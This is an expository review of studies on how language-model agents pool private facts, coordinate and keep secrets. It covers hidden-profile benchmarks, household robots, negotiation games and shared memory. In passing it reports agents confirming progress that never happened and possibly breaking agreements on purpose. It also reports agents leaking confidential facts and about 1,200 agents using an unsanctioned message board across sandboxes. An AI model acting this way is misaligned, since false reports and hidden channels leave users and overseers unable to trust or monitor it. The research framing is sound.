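In some simulations, one model writes every character's lines, so it has even more information than the scene record. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of simulating a conversation between two characters with private goals. In the first, a single model had all the information and wrote the whole script. In the second, each character had its own agent, which was given only that character's information. The third also used two agents, but each was given the other's goals and secrets too. The researchers ran 450 conversations of each kind with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral-8x7B.

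In one task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In a scripted example, Donovan has five friends but begins by asking about Jacob, the only one Benjamin also knows. A random choice would have been Jacob one time in five. Neither character says anything false or reveals a secret, so a reader who saw only the conversation might think they were lucky. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in scripts and 39% of the way through with separate agents.

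The scripted characters also agreed on a price in 94% of bargaining conversations, compared with 30% for separate agents. Extra knowledge explains only part of the difference between the methods. Two agents who could see each other's information did about as well as the scriptwriter at finding a mutual friend, but significantly worse at bargaining. The scriptwriter seems to have been inclined to end every conversation in agreement. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the scripts and then had it play separate agents, it agreed on a price in 93% of conversations but hardly improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to reach agreements, but it couldn't name the right friend as the scripted characters did, because each agent couldn't see the other's list.

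Both models are now very old, and newer ones may do much better as separate agents. The warning about method still applies, especially to simulations of how news spreads. In *Generative Agents* (2023), a well-known simulation of a small town, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. She told others, Maria invited Klaus, and five agents turned up at the right time. Each agent kept its own memory of what it perceived. But Zhou and colleagues found in the project's code that an early version had generated conversations in much the same way as a script, which *Generative Agents* hadn't reported. They don't say whether this affected the party.

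If Klaus's prompt had included Isabella's plans, he could have come without an invitation, and a researcher counting guests would have wrongly concluded that the news had reached him. Similarly, two agents could seem to have established common ground when each was only repeating a record that both could read. In Visual Allusions, by contrast, the outsiders had separate prompts without the stories, so they could understand an allusion only from the clue and the cards or from their general knowledge.

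Problems of this kind could easily go unnoticed in the wider literature. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour against six requirements and found that 91.1% broke at least one. When the researchers repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, many of the reported group effects disappeared or reversed. The requirements include that agents really interact and can't tell what the experiment is about, but none deals specifically with whether an agent has information that only another agent should have. A simulation could therefore pass the audit and still have this fault.

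A researcher could adapt Zhang's twin scenes to check whether agents use information nobody has told them. They could run the same simulated town many times, with the party at the café in half the runs and at the library in the other half. Agents who haven't been told where the party is should go to the café equally often in both halves. If they go more often when the party is there, they are getting the information from somewhere other than conversation.

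## Groups whose members each hold a different fact

When each agent has its own prompt, a fact that only one agent holds can reach the others only through conversation. Psychologists use a design called the hidden profile to study how well people pass on such facts. In this design, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know individually. Nobody has a reason to conceal anything, so the only task is to turn private knowledge into common ground.

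### Choosing a student president

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A.

In other groups, the researchers divided the information. In one version, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and a different two from everyone else. Each student also read all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Between them, the four students had the complete profiles. Yet only 18% of the groups with divided information chose A. In the version described here, 25% of students preferred A before the discussion and 20% afterwards.

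Stasser and Titus attribute this partly to probability. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four then comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. Shared facts would therefore come up more often even if nobody preferred to discuss them. The students also tended to argue for the candidate they already favoured, which kept facts about A's strengths out of the conversation.

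People may also have social reasons to repeat shared facts. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that group members rate each other as more capable when they mention things everyone knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that three-person groups discussed shared facts more than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their choices.

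### Four village leaders and three routes

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use an example in which four leaders must evacuate a village after heavy rain. All four know seven facts:

- A bridge over the river leads to West City.
- A tunnel leads to East Town.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill.
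- West City has hotels ready with supplies.
- East Town offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy.
- A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill.

On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

1. The river is just below the bridge.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. The supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
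4. A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The river and the dam together mean the bridge will probably flood. The truck and the fire together mean nobody can get through the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway.

A leader could easily leave out a relevant fact here without meaning to. The truck's route seems unrelated to the evacuation until someone mentions the fire, so the third leader has to share it even if it seems unimportant, in case somebody else knows the fact that makes it matter.

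### Sixty-five tasks for groups of models

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. To check each generated task, they had GPT-4.1 agents answer it without discussion. They kept the task if the agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when each had only the shared facts and one private fact.

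In the main test, the agents discuss the problem in turns and then vote, without being told that their information differs. Across 15 models, an average of 30.1% of agents voted for the right option after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), 59 of the tasks have three options and the other six have four, so random guessing would score about 33%. Discussion helped, since every model scored below 22% beforehand, but it only raised the average to roughly chance.

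Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion, compared with about 98% when it had all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than with all the facts. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would do in a group.

### People and GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks

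Li and colleagues wrote three tasks and gave them to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes. The table shows how often individual people and GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a full set of facts, but worse at assembling one through discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. However, people could write as much as they liked, while the models were instructed to keep each reply to one or two sentences.

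People and models could get similar scores but fail for different reasons. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarises 65 studies in which human groups talked mostly about shared facts, but warns against concluding that artificial agents have the same bias. A person may forget a fact before getting a chance to mention it, whereas an agent can reread its prompt on every turn.

### More rounds, other prompts and larger groups

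Li and colleagues then varied the discussions between GPT-4.1 agents, mostly on the same three tasks. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. With so few tasks, the drop after 15 rounds could also be due to chance.

Asking the agents to be cooperative or to reason step by step made little difference. Asking them to be very confrontational left groups unable to reach a majority for the right answer. Having just one of four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

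Groups also did worse as they grew. Accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four and 2.3% with seven, although six agents did better than five. Li and colleagues treat this as a warning against adding agents to pool more information, but each new agent also brings another fact that the group needs, so accuracy could fall even if agents shared their facts just as readily. If each fact independently had an 80% chance of coming up, three agents would assemble all their facts 51% of the time and seven agents 21% of the time. The larger groups also had only five tasks per size, and their tasks differed from those given to the smaller groups.

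### Making the agents say what they know

Li and colleagues tested several changes on 18 tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. One change automatically included everything in each agent's prompt in its first message. Another added an extra agent to summarise the discussion after each round.

The study also tested a structured protocol. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol doesn't tell the agents that their information differs.

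| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | Not reported |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Everything disclosed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% | Not reported |

The last row is good evidence that the agents can use the facts once somebody has stated them. People seem less able to do this. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had participants read a record of a discussion in which everyone had disclosed everything, yet the participants rarely found the right answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model that moderated human discussions got people to share more information, but their choices didn't improve.

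The gains from the structured protocol may be smaller than they look, because the scores for ordinary discussion are oddly low. On these 18 tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash got 17.3% and GPT-4.1 got 3.7%, compared with 55.0% and about 34% on the full 65-task benchmark. Either the sample was unusually hard or the discussions ran differently. Even compared with GPT-4.1's score on the full benchmark, the protocol would more than double its accuracy.

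The protocol may also work because agents run out of shared facts to contribute. Each agent in HiddenBench holds one private fact and an average of about four shared ones. An agent that must contribute up to four facts over two rounds and avoids repeating what others have said will soon reach its private fact, without having to think about what the others know.

### Whether rare facts deserve more attention

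Imel and colleagues measured how strongly HiddenBench rewards a preference for private facts by asking Qwen2.5-7B to decide from different sets of notes. The model was right 91.3% of the time with only the private facts, 5.6% with only the shared facts and 35.4% with no notes. An agent could therefore do very well by favouring whatever nobody else had mentioned, without judging whether it was good evidence.

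Real groups can't assume that their private facts are the helpful ones. Imel and colleagues wrote 60 new tasks that varied who held the helpful facts and who held the misleading ones. After a scripted discussion that included every fact, a program kept only some of them as notes for the final decision. When the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, giving priority to the rarest facts led to the right answer at least 90% of the time. When the researchers swapped these roles, accuracy fell to between 18% and 40%. Averaged over all the arrangements, keeping the rarest facts was no better than choosing at random.

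The researchers also found a bias toward shared facts that appears after the discussion. Each line of the notes carried tags naming the agents who had stated the fact. Given all the facts in a typical hidden profile, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them. It evidently gave extra weight to facts that several agents had stated. That would be sensible if the agents had observed the facts independently, but the researchers had given them all the same text.

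In ordinary HiddenBench discussions, only 1.7% of the private facts appeared in full in any message from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents. If each agent had shared one of its facts at random in each of the two rounds, over a third would have appeared. The researchers counted only near-exact wording, so they would have missed paraphrased facts. The groups' majority vote was right in 24.6% of discussions, while the same model scored 89.7% when it had all the facts. A model that read the whole transcript before deciding did worse than one with no notes.

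### Not suspecting and not acting

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents don't reason about what others might know but haven't said. The agents may never suspect that their information differs, or they may suspect it and do nothing about it.

At first, an agent has little reason to suspect that the others hold different facts, because its prompt says "You have received the following information" without indicating that anyone else received something different. If the agent takes its facts to be common ground, good audience design means not repeating them in a short message. It may therefore omit a private fact because it wrongly believes the others know it, not because it failed to consider them. This resembles the untold condition of the shared-story game, where GPT-5 rarely used its stories.

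Each fact that an agent hears for the first time during the discussion is evidence that the agents' prompts differ. Li and colleagues report that the better models noticed this, made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me", and asked for more. Weaker models agreed on an option before any agent had shared a private fact.

In the three-task experiments, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when a prompt told them that their information differed, and to 46.7% when another prompt told them to share everything they knew. Agents who had all the facts from the start reached 73.3%. Telling agents about the difference therefore closed about 27% of the gap, and telling them to share closed about 47%. Not suspecting the difference seems to explain part of the failure, but not most of it.

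These shares are rough, because they come from one model and three tasks. The limit on message length also makes it harder for an agent to share everything, since a leader in the evacuation task would have to fit eight facts into a sentence or two or spread them over several turns. The limit didn't apply when the researchers disclosed everything automatically. Some of the apparent failure to act may therefore come from agents obeying the length limit in their prompt. A better experiment would remove the limit and vary only the sentence about the asymmetry, on all 65 tasks.

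Stasser and Titus warned all the students in their study that other group members might have information they lacked, but most groups still chose the wrong candidate.

Agents can also act on a suspicion by asking a question, but automatic disclosure and the structured protocol both make agents share what they know, so neither tests whether they would ask. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes a design that could separate telling from asking. Pairs of agents may only volunteer information, only ask for it, do both, or do neither. Running HiddenBench under the same four rules would show whether agents that can't volunteer their facts would learn each other's by asking.

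A prompt can also ask a model to work out what another party believes before it acts. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 390 requests from simulated users who had misunderstood their own problem, such as someone who wants to reinstall a package that is already there. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 13 points higher when it was asked to infer the user's beliefs and apply them in the same reply than when it was asked only for a solution. In these tests the request itself revealed the misunderstanding, whereas an agent in a hidden profile may have no such clue.

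### Agents that know which facts are theirs alone

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a hidden profile task in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. The prompt tells each agent which notes only it holds. In every round, an agent recommends an option and may share one private clue. The researchers also ask it separately for an answer that they say nobody will see.

They describe the discussion with three rates. The first, c, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public. The second, a, is how often an agent that does so also gives the majority's answer in private. The third, γ, is how much more often agents who see disagreement switch to the right answer than away from it. Suppose nearly everyone starts out wrong. The few agents who are right grow in number if voiced disagreement wins over more agents than conformity loses:

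(1 − c) × γ > c × a

This holds when c is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, for example, the group can recover only if dissenting agents conceal their view less than about 55% of the time.

Across nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their own limit. Telling agents to answer honestly made them conform less, and telling them to value cohesion made them conform more. But models that reason before answering stayed above the limit under every instruction, because they so often adopted the majority's answer in private too. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. (Moving toward the majority isn't always a mistake. Three other agents' answers would be good evidence if those agents had reached them from different facts.)

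The reasoning models also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and keep the others to themselves, which is the second tendency Stasser and Titus described in people. The agents knew which clues were private, so ignorance can't explain why they didn't share them all. The study doesn't compare these agents with others who lacked that information, so it can't show how much knowing helped.

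### A program that asks the questions

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used a separate program to ask the agents for facts. After each message, it polls the agents on how likely they think each option is and estimates whether the message added anything new. It then chooses the next speaker and what to request. It may ask the agent who has spoken least for the facts that best separate the options, or ask for one relevant fact that nobody has shared yet. The program doesn't have any of the private facts.

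Over 12 models, HiddenBench accuracy averaged 26% with ordinary turn-taking and 83% with the best version of the program, which follows fixed rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the newer models, rose from 43.1% to 100%. It scored 95.4% when each agent had all the facts and didn't discuss them. The program's scores are all close to multiples of one forty-fifth, so the researchers may have run it on only 45 of the 65 tasks, but a difference in tasks could hardly explain gains this large. Removing the request to the quietest agent lowered accuracy the most.

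Newer models therefore still have the problem, but simply asking agents for facts nobody has mentioned overcomes most of it. An agent can evidently find such a fact by comparing its prompt with the transcript, but usually doesn't do so unasked. The request also tells agents that unshared facts may exist, so these results don't separate the effect of knowing that from the effect of being asked.

HiddenBench hardly tests whether agents can choose the right evidence to share, because each agent has about five short facts and can easily send them all. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes this choice from whether a message format can carry the necessary information and whether recipients use the evidence correctly. *TeamGym* (2026) makes the choice harder with team decisions in law, finance, medicine and software. In one version the agents receive their separate facts directly,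 and in another they receive source documents that contain them. An agent with a long legal file can't paste all of it into the conversation, so it has to judge which passages the other agents lack and need.

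## Agents at simulated work

The facts in a hidden profile stay the same while agents discuss them, but agents at work can change the facts as they act. If one robot moves a cup while its partner is in another room, the partner may look for the cup in its old place. Working agents therefore have to keep updating their common ground, and sometimes they also have to keep some information private. Researchers have studied both problems in simulated homes, negotiations and offices.

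### Two robots in one house

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, put a four-legged robot and a humanoid in a simulated home and gave them joint tasks, such as putting an apple on the kitchen counter and a book on the shelf. The two start in different rooms, and each keeps its own record of what it has seen. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch on things. The researchers compared silent agents with agents that could send messages, either by giving up a turn or without giving one up. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

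| Condition | Tasks completed | Both chose the same action on the same object | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| A message uses up a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |

Talking nearly eliminated duplicated work, but the agents completed fewer tasks. When messages used a turn, success also fell, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. (The rates in the table are impossible for the 80 tasks the researchers say they compared, but they all fit 51, so the sample may have been smaller.) Duplication may have protected the silent agents, since either one could make up for the other's mistakes. Agents that divide the work have to rely on what their partner tells them.

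The agents' messages were often unreliable. When messages used up a turn, the agents referred to objects and places 511 times. Both agents had seen the object or place in 110 cases, only the speaker had in 59, only the listener had in 5, and neither had in 337. So only about 12% of the references told the listener about something new that the speaker had seen. When messages didn't use up a turn, the share was 8%, and the agents kept repeating nearly identical status reports. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe a typical failure in which the agents plan around an object that neither has seen, confirm progress that never happened and stop too early.

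The count of unseen things may be too high. In one task, the robot reported that it had put a toy pineapple on a kitchen counter and told the humanoid to put some toy food beside it. The researchers' program classified two of the four things in this message as unseen by either agent. If the report was true, the robot must have seen at least three of them, so at least one was misclassified. The agents finished that task, whereas silent agents completed only a third of it.

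The researchers measure how well the agents' pictures of the scene agree by dividing the number of things both agents know about by the number at least one knows about. They calculate this first from what the agents have seen, then again after adding what the agents have heard from each other. The change is meant to show what talking contributes. It was −0.15 when messages used up a turn and −0.05 when they were free. After the researchers removed references to things neither agent had seen, the corresponding changes were +0.19 and +0.06.

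The sign of these numbers is less informative than it seems, because the measure adds whatever a message mentions to the listener's knowledge but not to the speaker's. If the robot mentions a cup that doesn't exist, the measure counts a disagreement, even though both agents may now believe the cup exists. Without references to unseen things, a message can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The study gives good evidence that few messages passed on real observations, but it doesn't show that talking made the agents' beliefs diverge, because they may have built common ground on false beliefs.

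### Watching, pooling and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, used the same kind of household tasks but allowed no messages. They varied what each agent learned about its partner. In some runs, an agent could see what its partner was doing, and which objects the partner could see, whenever they were in the same room. In others, two agents in the same room automatically pooled the locations of every object they knew about, with no record of who had found what. The researchers could also ask an agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. They ran 1,000 tasks in each condition with four models. The table shows results for the weakest and strongest models, with time measured in simulator steps.

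| Information about the partner | Llama 3.1 8B, success | Llama 3.1 8B, steps | DeepSeek V3.2, success | DeepSeek V3.2, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 4,214 | 82.3% | 3,857 |
| Pooled object locations | 54.3% | 4,914 | 82.2% | 2,951 |
| What the partner is doing | 58.8% | 4,022 | 83.6% | 3,112 |
| Both | 62.3% | 3,781 | 82.4% | 2,794 |
| Both, plus a prediction | 57.2% | 3,890 | 80.0% | 3,551 |

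Pooling saved DeepSeek almost a quarter of its time. Seeing the partner also saved time, and it cut needless moves from 38% to 28% of DeepSeek's actions. But pooling alone made Llama worse. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that Llama couldn't connect the new information with anything its partner had done. Pooling gives both agents the same facts without telling either that the other has them, as the separate emails did for Fred and Barney. DeepSeek could use the facts anyway, but Llama benefited only when it could also see its partner at work.

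Asking agents to predict their partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. It also made them mention their partner more often, in 55% to 100% of their decisions instead of 10% to 53%. The researchers think agents relied on their predictions too early. An agent that predicts its partner will fetch a plate may leave the plate alone, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches it. Even when both agents could see everything, the Llama models wrongly predicted the type of action their partner would take next more than half the time. The reply format may also have lowered success, because each reply was limited to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the prediction used some of them.

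With pooled information, three of the four models worked faster or about as fast, while conversation lowered success in every model Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tried. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but the accuracy of the information the agents received also differed. The simulator supplied the pooled locations, so they could not include objects an agent had made up.

### Agreements that break down

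Agents can also know the same facts and still fail to agree on a plan or keep to it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies this in a game where two agents buy materials from a limited supply. Each has private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither scores. Each game has four rounds.

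The researchers ran 720 games between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only scenarios that each model had solved alone when it knew both agents' projects, so the models could find the best joint plan. Agents did much better when they could exchange messages. When their interests conflicted most, two copies of a model achieved the highest possible joint score in 33.0% of rounds with messages and 7.5% without. When their interests were fully compatible, they did so in 70.2% of rounds with messages and 39.7% without.

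Yao and colleagues describe four kinds of failure:

- **Lost history.** When one partner's memory was wiped after every round, GPT-5 mini and Qwen reached the best joint score less often, by 6 and 8 points. Claude did slightly better.
- **Sticking to an early plan.** Of 339 cases where a plan had worked but could have been improved, the agents repeated it unchanged in 29%.
- **Equal splits.** The agents ordered equal amounts of a material in 12.5% of rounds, and about 49% of those rounds fell short of the best joint score.
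- **Broken agreements.** A model that read the transcripts found a broken agreement in 42% of the rounds where the agents ordered too much.

The case against equal splits is weak, because about 48% of all rounds in the published results fell short of the best score. In some broken agreements, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out its order from scratch without mentioning its own proposal. The plan was common ground in the conversation but had no effect on the decision. Some agents may also have broken agreements on purpose, because each agent scores only from its own projects and the best joint plan can favour its partner. The researchers have not yet separated lapses from deliberate defection.

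Yao and colleagues also looked at whether agents recover from failure. After ordering too much, a pair almost never placed the same orders again, and it scored in 83% of the following rounds. The researchers take this as a sign of learning, but the agents avoided ordering too much in 84% of all rounds, so they did no better after a failure than in general. The agents may still have learned something, since most failures came in the games with the greatest conflict, where they avoided ordering too much in only 75% of rounds.

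In another test, the researchers gave Qwen and GPT-5 mini a full description of each other's projects. The judging model found that an agent misunderstood its partner's situation in 1% of rounds, down from 38%, and the agents ordered too much in 8% of rounds, down from 12%. But they broke agreements in about as many rounds as before (14%) and reached the best joint score no more often. Full disclosure had solved most of the problem in HiddenBench, where all the agents wanted the same answer. Here the agents also had to settle on one of several good plans and trust each other to follow it, so, like the two prisoners, each needed to know what the other would do as well as what the other knew.

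When partners' interests conflicted, pairing a model with a copy of itself gave no advantage. Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best possible joint score, compared with 64% for two copies of Claude and 68% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

Models also have trouble following how people build common ground. In Zhu, Bradford and colleagues' *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026), three people with different side views of a Lego structure told a fourth how to build it, and leading models struggled to infer which facts the group had come to share.

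### A notebook that other agents can read

All these agents worked with a partner they could see, talk to or at least expect. The agents in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) were not told to expect one. Each of the four agents received an arithmetic problem and a place to store notes. The prompts mentioned no other agents and presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four used the same one. Two of the problems were halves of one calculation. In one example, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, though neither had the other's number.

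With GPT-6 Astra, both agents reported the right product in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store and exactly the same prompt, neither version of the experiment produced a joint success.

The agents succeeded because they took notes. One agent saved its sum as C_B, looked at the store again later and found an entry called C_A, its own problem's name for the missing number. It didn't need to know that another agent had written the entry. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their sums in all 50 runs, whether the store was shared or private, so there is no sign that they were writing for a reader. Across the main experiment, 381 agents needed a partner's number and read another agent's note. Only 21 of them mentioned anyone else in their recorded reasoning, and none of those 21 was a GPT-6 Astra agent.

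In one run, two agents with unrelated problems happened to save their results under the same name. One had stored 52 but later found 77 under that name. It decided that 77 was incorrect and reported 52.

Whether agents read each other's notes depended mostly on one sentence in the prompt, which told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's note fell from 50 to 1. The agents looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and didn't look again after their partner had written something.

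Claude Sonnet 5 and several Gemini models rarely read each other's notes because they rarely wrote any. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in at least 48 of 50 runs. The models therefore differed in their habits of writing and checking notes, and the results are weak evidence of how well they understand other agents.

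This is the clearest case yet of agents using shared information without common ground. It resembles the games in which Gemini-2.5-Pro alluded to stories but showed no sign that it knew GPT-5 had them too. Before taking joint success as evidence of collaboration, researchers should repeat the task with private stores and record which agent wrote each note.

### What agents tell their collaborators

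Agents that work for different people often have to cooperate without telling each other everything. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 simulated negotiations in which three to seven agents try to agree on something like a budget or an admissions decision. Each agent has some facts it may share and some it should keep private. In one example, an official named Ben wants a quick deal on renewable energy because of a data centre that a confidentiality agreement forbids him to reveal. Ben's agent tells a power company that a "new mega project" is coming.

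The agents can message the whole group or chosen members, and they have ten rounds to agree unanimously on a proposal. In one condition, the prompt specifies which facts are private and sets penalties for revealing them. In the other, the agents must work out what is sensitive. GPT-5 then reads the whole conversation and judges how much of each private fact the agents revealed.

| Model | Facts leaked, privacy left to the agent | Facts leaked, privacy stated | Revealed in full, privacy stated | All agents agreed, privacy left to the agent |
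|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% | 13.5% |

Stating what was private helped only a little. Most of the leaks were hints, which are hard to judge fairly. The judge is asked, for example, whether the conversation shows that a chairman has a personal financial interest in a project. Because the question reveals the secret, the judge may see a hint that no collaborator would have understood. The judge also reads private messages between other agents. A better test would ask each collaborator what it now believes about the chairman, based only on the messages it received. Some of those beliefs would be guesses, but twin scenarios with different secrets, like those used to study role-play,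 could separate guesses from leaks.

Juneja and colleagues report that agents tended to do better at the task when they leaked more, and they see a trade-off between privacy and success. However, talkative agents might both leak more and negotiate better, even if the leaks themselves don't help. Comparing models gives mixed evidence for the trade-off. GPT-4 leaked the most and reached agreement most often, but GPT-5 leaked the least and its proposals generally met the most requirements. GPT-5 also scored the proposals, so it may have favoured its own.

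An earlier version of the benchmark, also called *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025), includes a small comparison with people. When asked whether a fact was private, models wrongly called private facts shareable 35% of the time on average, compared with 10% for people. Recognising a secret is only part of the task, though. In one negotiation from this version, an agent asked for more computer chips on behalf of a research team. In reply to a routine question, it revealed that the team could manage with fewer by working overtime, which was true and relevant but undermined the team's request.

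### Answers that depend on who asks

An assistant in a group chat has to keep track of several people. If an engineer who works on language models asks about a "token", she probably means a unit of text, while a colleague who designs login systems may mean a security credential. In Yang, Lai and colleagues' *GroupMemBench* (2026), assistants answer questions about long workplace conversations, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. GPT-5 wrote the conversations, giving each participant a role, a style and a level of expertise.

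The researchers tested eight systems for storing or searching the conversations. GPT-5 answered questions using what each system retrieved. With the best system, it answered 46.0% of all questions correctly, and 37.7% of those in which the asker used different terms from the person who had supplied the information. On questions about decisions that had since changed, no system exceeded 27.1%. A simple keyword search of the original messages scored 43.2% overall, beating four of the five systems designed as memories for agents.

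Yang and colleagues blame the way these memories condense conversations. A memory designed for one user may replace an old statement with a new one, even if two different people made them and both are still true. When vocabulary differed, GPT-5 answered incorrectly more than 60% of the time with nearly every system, even when the system had found the right message. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, built the memories, so a stronger model might preserve more.

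The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if a simpler search-based assistant failed it, and rewrote it if the assistant succeeded. This selects hard questions, but it can also select badly worded ones. The scores therefore show which kinds of question are harder and which systems do better, but not how often an assistant would fail in an ordinary office.

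The benchmark also tests only half of audience design. It requires the assistant to work out what the asker means, but doesn't check whether the asker could understand the reply. It could test more directly whether the assistant takes the asker into account by posing the same question under two people's names and giving credit only if both answers are right.

### From simulated work to real use

None of these studies followed agents doing real jobs for real users, and very little of this has been observed in deployed systems. The closest evidence comes from an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board.

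Simulations are good at identifying causes. Because Abrahamsson and colleagues controlled who could read the store, they could show that sharing it made joint success possible. It would be hard to tell from a company's records whether an agent learned a fact from a colleague, a shared file or its own search. Simulations can also show that a remedy fails, as when negotiators knew everything about each other's projects and still broke their agreements.

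These experiments can't show how often such failures happen in practice. MAGPIE accepts only scenarios with a conflict and a secret that matters to the outcome, so its leak rate of 25% can't be used to estimate how often agents would leak secrets while scheduling ordinary meetings. Real users might notice a misunderstanding and correct it, which would make failures rarer. They might also leave agents running for months with colleagues who come and go, which none of the experiments lasted long enough to test. GPT-5 rated GroupMemBench's conversations about as highly as a month of real group chats on most measures, but realistic wording doesn't show that employees would ask the same questions.

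A field study would need records of what the sender and recipient of each message had read, and whether either knew about the other's access. Most systems may not keep such records. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend logging the author of every entry in a shared memory, which would supply part of this information. Researchers would still have to ask some recipients what they had understood.
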